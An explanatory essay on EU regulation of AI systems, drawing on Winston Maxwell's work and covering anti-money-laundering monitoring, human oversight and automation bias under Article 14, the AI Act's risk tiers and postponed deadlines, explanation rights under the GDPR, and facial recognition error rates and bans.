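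Each problem has a proposed remedy. Legislation should specify the data and monitoring practices and leave sensitive details to confidential rulings, as in cybersecurity law. Police should tell banks which reports proved useful. Banks should reserve their most intrusive profiling for high-risk customers and transactions, and an independent body should examine the whole system, including the part that police control.

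The 2020 summary goes further and calls the analysis of all customers' transactions illegal under two judgments of the EU Court of Justice, *Digital Rights Ireland* and *Tele2 Sverige-Watson*. Those cases concerned telecoms data, so they support the argument by analogy, but a court might see banking differently because a bank must process its customers' payments anyway. The summary also finds that AI makes most of the existing problems worse without changing their causes, and adds one new problem, explainability. EDRi's *Outsourcing crime control* (2026), a guest article by the campaign group Privacy First, predicts that a revised EU package in mid-2027 will expand the monitoring further.

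Secrecy limits how much an explanation can help a suspect. AML law forbids banks to tell customers they have been reported, because a warning could help criminals move their money. Bertrand and colleagues accept secrecy during an investigation but would require banks to inform the person afterwards, unless the authorities object. Customers who do not know about a report cannot contest it, so one of Maxwell's five controls is missing. The analyst has to consider innocent explanations that the customer has no chance to offer.

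A court in The Hague ruled that the Dutch government's system for finding welfare fraud violated human rights because it lacked transparency. In *Netherlands Welfare Case Sheds Light on Explainable AI for AML-CFT*, Maxwell and Vamparys say they think the same reasoning could apply to opaque AML algorithms.

The EU Court of Justice was more specific in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a challenge to the directive under which national authorities screen airline passengers for links to terrorism and serious crime. The Court noted that at least five out of six people flagged by automated screening in 2018 and 2019 were false matches. It required officers to review each match individually, using clear and objective criteria, and to keep records. It also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own criteria without human intervention, partly because opacity might make it impossible to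 understand why a program had flagged someone. Reviewers therefore need to understand an alert to review it properly.

The judgment also allows authorities to withhold the criteria from passengers during the administrative stage, but passengers must be able to understand how the criteria work well enough to decide whether to go to court, where a judge can examine them. Something similar could work for AML if banks gave delayed notice. However, the ruling applies to public authorities and passenger data, so its extension to private banks is arguable but not settled. The ruling also leaves open how much an analyst must understand about a complex model that engineers train once and then leave unchanged.

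### Article 14 and automation bias

Maxwell ends his talk by recommending that organisations distinguish the purposes of oversight and measure each separately, divide tasks and responsibilities clearly between people and machines and between teams, and test the human and the machine together. For AML, a bank might measure errors by slipping cases with known answers into the analysts' queue, and measure responsibility by checking whether the analysts' written reasons would make sense to an outsider.

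*Article 14* of the AI Act, on human oversight, matches his three conditions fairly closely. Providers, the companies that develop high-risk systems, must enable overseers to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, "remain aware" of automation bias, and disregard, override or stop the system. A bank's AML monitoring probably falls outside the Act's high-risk list, so Article 14 is more of a benchmark here than a legal duty.

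Article 14 is further from the recommendations. It gives oversight one broad aim, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and doesn't separate error detection from fair procedure or responsibility. It also doesn't expressly require testing the human and the system as a team.

Its most concrete safeguard requires two people to separately confirm a biometric identification before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law may waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The benefit depends on how independent the two reviewers are. If each accepts 30% of false matches, both would accept only 9% when they judge independently, but could accept nearly 30% when the same convincing display misleads them.

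Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, share Maxwell's concern that a human may fail as a safeguard, and examine who is legally responsible for preventing it. Article 14, which they believe is the first EU provision to name a cognitive bias, puts the duty on providers. Yet the deployer, the organisation using the system, controls many causes of automation bias, such as workload, training and the working environment. A software company can display a warning about over-reliance, but the bank decides how many alerts an analyst must clear each day. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers plausibly have a duty too, because Article 26 requires them to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

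They also argue that a warning is not enough. Article 14 requires systems that people can "effectively" oversee, so in their view someone must assess whether the measures work. This is close to Maxwell's third recommendation, and it is a better reading than one that would let a provider comply by adding a warning to the manual.

Laux and Ruschemeier add that a provider anxious to comply might encourage overseers to doubt the system, and they might then overturn too many correct results, like the 29 in the example above. Article 14 mentions automation bias but no other bias, such as algorithm aversion, which leads people to distrust algorithms even when these are more accurate. Analysts who see false alerts all day seem likely to develop it. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the Act's technical standards refer to current research on human-AI interaction as a whole, which seems better than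 adding biases to the law one by one.

They are less confident than Maxwell about testing. They describe empirically testing each oversight arrangement as a possible "gold standard" but doubt that lawmakers will require something so expensive. As an alternative, they suggest a checklist verified by psychologists. Proving bias afterwards is also difficult, because one bad decision could have many causes, and sometimes people don't agree on the right answer. In their example, the provider of a hiring system considers it fair if women's selection rate is at least 80% of men's. If three of ten women and four of ten men get interviews, the ratio is 75% and the system fails. The employer may still consider the selection fair, and EU discrimination law might require a different assessment.

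AML is easier in one respect, since a large bank has thousands of timestamped decisions to check for signs of inattention. But the bank still needs to know which alerts were justified. The police feedback that Bertrand and colleagues propose would therefore help with testing as well as with proportionality, although police investigate too few reports to show whether every alert was justified.

A bank could follow Article 14 and still have trouble under the GDPR. In a 2023 case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU Court of Justice ruled that calculating a score counts as an automated decision when a lender's final decision depends heavily on it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can meet the AI Act's oversight requirements and still count as automated under the GDPR, even when the person in charge has real power to decide. Maxwell told Carnot TSN that humans will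 always have to decide whether to report a customer to Tracfin, because leaving the decision to a machine would violate fundamental rights. On the reasoning in *SCHUFA*, a bank may not meet that requirement for a human decision if its analysts approve almost everything a model recommends, even if they have formal authority to reject it.

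## Risk-based regulation, the EU AI Act and facial recognition

Under risk-based regulation, the duties attached to a product or activity grow with the harm it could do. The AI Act mostly ranks AI systems by their use. It adds almost no new rules for image-recognition software that sorts holiday photographs, but sets strict ones when police use the same software to look for suspects. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and it counts harm to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety.

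### The Act's categories and timetable

| Category | Examples | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk | Social scoring, building face databases by scraping the internet | Ban, in some cases with exceptions |
| High risk: listed uses | Hiring, university admission, credit scoring | Risk management, documentation, logs, human oversight |
| High risk: regulated products | AI safety components in medical devices or lifts | Similar duties, combined with existing product rules |
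| Limited risk | Chatbots, deepfakes | Tell people that they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters | No significant new duties |

Separate rules cover general-purpose models, which can serve many uses.

*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that these categories could not be derived by multiplying probability by severity. A harm that scores 1,000 for severity and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening has an expected score of 0.1. A harm that scores 1 and has a 1 in 2 chance has an expected score of 0.5, so a regulator who looked only at expected harm would worry more about the less severe one. The Act nevertheless treats some harms as unacceptable however unlikely they are. Maxwell's 2017 constraint against "extremely high" harm to a right works in the same way.

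The first bans have applied since February 2025. The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

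### Maxwell on the draft and the final text

In a December 2021 interview, *AI Act* (Caulier, 2021), Maxwell said that AI was already regulated. The GDPR covered personal data, and other laws covered medical devices, cars and banks' trading models. He thought machine learning still raised a new problem. Conventional software follows a specification, so a wrong output means a bug. A machine-learning model is right most of the time, but it can rely on irrelevant patterns in its training data, and some error is unavoidable.

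Maxwell gave the example of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. He said its software had learned to expect people near crossings and misclassified the pedestrian, who was walking a bicycle across the road elsewhere. The supervising driver wasn't paying attention. Maxwell suggested adding safeguards to such models, perhaps by combining them with software that follows explicit rules.

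Maxwell also said in the interview that people accept a statistical profile when it chooses their music, but that being judged solely on one for a job, a loan or a tax audit denies their individuality. This concern is more specific to AI than unavoidable error, which regulators also accept when they approve medicines that fail some patients. He traced it to the Tricot report of 1975, which led to France's first data protection law. He wanted algorithms to inform human decision-makers without replacing them, but acknowledged that people have biases too, saying that judges give harsher prison decisions when they are hungry. The best-known study of this effect examined Israeli parole hearings, and critics dispute it because the order of the cases wasn't random.

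By April 2022 he had more specific doubts, which he described in *Introducing Winston Maxwell* (2022), an interview with the Brussels think tank CERRE. He thought a list of high-risk uses would always have gaps. The draft Act's definition of AI covered decades-old statistical methods and rule-based programs, and the draft relied on the CE mark, which certifies the safety of products such as refrigerators, to deal with human rights. He also complained that the GDPR and the draft Act defined high risk in "separate silos", and proposed that any AI application that was high-risk under the GDPR should also be high-risk under the Act.

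The final Act meets some of these objections. Its recitals exclude software that only follows rules written by people, and the Commission can add uses to the high-risk list. Article 27 requires public bodies and some companies, including banks that score borrowers, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use a high-risk system. They can build on an assessment already made under the GDPR. But legislators did not align the Act's definition of high risk with the GDPR's, and they were probably right. A retailer that profiles millions of loyalty-card holders may well need a GDPR assessment, and under Maxwell's proposal its software would then need the same certification as a hiring system.

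The doubt about the CE mark remains. Providers check their own systems for most listed uses, and can rely on technical standards that turn the Act's general duties into detailed specifications. *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that standards built around fundamental rights are "not self-evident", and calls for everyone affected to help write them. Maxwell contributes to this standardisation work. In Simmons & Simmons' *Fit or misfit*, the head of Bavaria's data protection authority worries that declarations of conformity will create a false sense of trust.

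### The tension with the GDPR

At a Paris seminar in February 2024, summarised in Cevipof-OFCE's *L'intelligence artificielle* (2024), Maxwell said that the GDPR made it harder to gather training data in Europe than in the United States. He also said that fundamental rights were what mattered. That July, Télécom Paris announced an article in which he asked how to make the GDPR and the AI Act fully compatible, and CNRS lists a talk of his on the two laws as visions of AI regulation "en tension" (in tension).

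His earlier statements supply much of the argument for such a tension. It can run as follows:

1. A machine-learning system makes some errors however carefully its provider designs it.
2. The AI Act is a product safety law. It lets a provider sell a high-risk system once the remaining, or "residual", risk is acceptable.
3. The GDPR protects a fundamental right that belongs to each individual.
4. Any interference with that right must be lawful and proportionate, and a low average error rate doesn't prove that it is.
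5. A system can therefore carry a CE mark and still be unlawful to use under the GDPR.

IAPP's *EU Digital Laws Mapping the Interplays EU AI Act* (2026) draws the same contrast between product safety and fundamental rights. The conclusion follows, but it doesn't mean the laws contradict each other. The Act expressly leaves the GDPR in force, so a bank must comply with both. The practical difficulty is that the bank must assess the same system twice, using different tests that may give different answers.

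A stricter rights-based objection is that no residual risk to a right is acceptable. If a benefits system wrongly cuts off even 1 in 1,000 of its two million claimants, 2,000 people go without money they are owed, and the correct decisions about everyone else do not compensate them.

This objection goes too far if it means that a system must make no errors, because human officials make mistakes too. The EU Court of Justice allowed the automated screening of air passengers to continue, within limits, despite its many false matches. But rights law requires that the 2,000 get reasons, reconsideration by a person, and access to a court. A provider's assessment is incomplete if it reports only the error rate and omits these safeguards.

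Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, called the draft's duty to reduce risks "as far as possible" unworkable. They preferred a reasonableness standard that takes account of costs and benefits, provided that regulators give detailed guidance and affected people have a say. The final Article 9 requires that risks be reduced as far as "technically feasible" and that the residual risk is "judged to be acceptable". It doesn't say how much risk is acceptable, and the first judge is the provider, which has an interest in selling the system. Maxwell's 2017 method also relied on interested judges when officials used it to rate their own minister's policy.

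Maxwell still does not reject risk management. Télécom Paris summarises his February 2025 article on trustworthy AI in public services as a call for a genuine risk-management policy.

### The 2023 report on meaningful explanations

People who want to contest an error need to know why the system produced its result. The 2020 framework compared the costs and benefits of explanations. In CERRE's *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), Maxwell and Bruno Dumas, a computer scientist at the University of Namur, examined what the law requires and what makes an explanation "meaningful", the word used in the GDPR. The French version of the GDPR says "utile", or useful, and Maxwell and Dumas likewise judge an explanation by whether it serves its purpose for the person who receives it.

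They find five purposes in European and French law. Explanations can help people contest a decision, or empower them by showing how a system treats them and what they could change. They can also help with controlling a system's performance, evaluating individual results, and keeping public administration transparent. The report matches these purposes to four audiences. For a police system that looks for terrorism risks, it recommends the following explanations:

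| Audience | System performance | Individual results | Empowerment | Contesting decisions | Public transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data science team | Global and local | – | – | – | – |
| Human operator | Global and local | Local | – | – | – |
| Citizen affected | – | – | Global | Global and local | Global and local |
| Regulator or judge | Global and local | Local | – | Global and local | Global and local |

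The designer must also consider which of four operational contexts applies: design and testing, human-on-the-loop monitoring, human-in-the-loop review, or a later challenge or investigation.

Maxwell and Dumas want providers to test explanations on real users and record why they chose one design over another. They say that four or five users are sometimes enough. A test that small may be enough to find a confusing label, but it can't show whether an explanation improves decisions. Even the much larger robo-adviser experiment could have missed a modest improvement. The report also overstates the result of that experiment, citing it as evidence that people who received explanations made more bad decisions, although the experiment found no significant effect on appropriate reliance.

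Maxwell and Dumas mainly criticized the draft Act for specifying global explanations in great detail but never mentioning local ones. The draft required that human overseers be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output, which would usually take a local explanation, but gave no guidance on providing one. They asked for an explicit reference to local explanations and for Commission guidelines that would apply across EU laws.

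Article 86 of the final Act goes some way towards this. A person can ask for an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system and the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions in which a human took part, so it reaches further than the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. But it excludes critical infrastructure and applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The wording also doesn't clearly prevent a bank from saying that a credit score counted heavily against an applicant without explaining the score.

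The GDPR may close that gap. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but the Court suggested that explaining how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. This is close to the counterfactual explanation in the earlier loan example. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

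The judgment confirms Maxwell and Dumas' view that the GDPR requires local explanations suited to their audience. It also makes Article 86 less urgent for credit applicants, who can use the GDPR while the Act's high-risk rules are postponed. Article 86 could matter more for someone rejected by a recruiter who considered an algorithm's ranking but made a real decision of their own.

### Facial recognition at a gate and in a crowd

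Software at an airport identity gate compares a traveller's face with the photograph in their passport, while live identification in a crowd compares every passing face with a list of wanted people. The two systems could use the same model and still pose very different risks.

Suppose a model wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons. At the gate, it would admit about one in a million impostors. In the crowd, 100,000 people walk past cameras linked to a list of 1,000 suspects, so the model makes 100 million comparisons and produces about 100 false matches. If ten of the passers-by are on the list and the model finds nine, more than 90% of its alerts are wrong.

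The consequences of an error also differ. A traveller whom the gate fails to recognise goes to an officer at a desk, whereas someone falsely matched in a crowd may be stopped by armed police. Travellers usually know that the gate is scanning them and may be able to use a staffed desk instead, but people in a public square can avoid the cameras only by staying away.

Maxwell and Stephan Clémençon, a mathematician at Télécom Paris and co-author of the 2020 framework, have argued that facial recognition cannot be perfectly fair. Suppose, for example, that a gate fails to recognise 5% of genuine travellers in both group A and group B, but accepts 1 in 10,000 impostors from group A and 4 in 10,000 from group B. The operator could equalise the impostor rates by requiring a closer match for group B. The gate might then fail to recognise 12% of group B's genuine travellers, so they would have to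 queue at the desk more than twice as often as group A's.

As long as the model distinguishes faces better in one group, the operator can equalise both kinds of error only by deliberately making the gate less accurate for that group. Better training data may narrow the gap, but until it closes, someone has to decide which inequality matters more. Equal rates of false matches should probably take priority when scanning a crowd, because false matches lead to police stops, while unequal delays may deserve more attention at a gate.

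### Deleting faces or keeping evidence

Immediately deleting face data protects privacy, but it also destroys evidence needed to investigate mistakes. If police stop the wrong person and the system has already deleted the image, an investigator can't rerun the comparison to see whether poor lighting, a bad reference photograph or the model caused the mistake. Missed suspects are even harder to study, because the system treats them like any other passer-by. To check for bias, an auditor also needs to know which group each person belongs to, and data on ethnic origin is sensitive.

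Article 12 of the AI Act requires logs for remote biometric identification to include the images that led to a match, the database searched, and the people who checked the result, but not images of everyone else. An auditor can therefore use these logs to study false matches, but not to find out how many suspects the system missed. Volunteers whose photographs are on a test list could walk past the cameras to measure how often the system misses people. This test would also allow checks for bias without storing strangers' faces.

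Article 10 allows providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias when other data is not enough, and requires them to delete it afterwards. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the Omnibus extends the legal basis for some of this processing. The change makes bias testing easier but gives no general permission to keep records of everyone who passes through a public place.

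### Where Article 5 and French law draw the line

The Act distinguishes between verifying a person's identity and identifying people in a crowd. Its high-risk list excludes biometric systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be. The Robert Schuman Foundation's *What to take away from the European law on artificial intelligence* lists live biometric identification by law enforcement in public places among the practices banned by Article 5, "with some important exceptions".

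Police may use live facial recognition to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, or to find suspects in certain serious crimes. A court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance, and national law must permit it. Using facial recognition on recorded footage is high-risk but not banned, although a blurred recording can also lead to a wrongful arrest.

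French law makes a similar distinction. Police can compare a suspect's photograph with those in a national criminal-records file. A 2023 law passed for the Paris Olympics allowed trials of software to detect events such as abandoned luggage, fires or dangerous crowding in live video, including on public transport. The law prohibited facial recognition and any other use of biometric data in these trials, and did not allow a decision about an individual to be based on the software's alerts alone.

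A system that doesn't identify people can't match a passenger to the wrong name, but it can still put rights at risk. Software that flags people lying on a station floor might repeatedly send guards to the same homeless person, even though it doesn't identify them. Article 5's ban on live identification applies only to law enforcement, so if a supermarket scans shoppers' faces to look for known thieves, the main obstacle is the GDPR's restrictions on biometric data.
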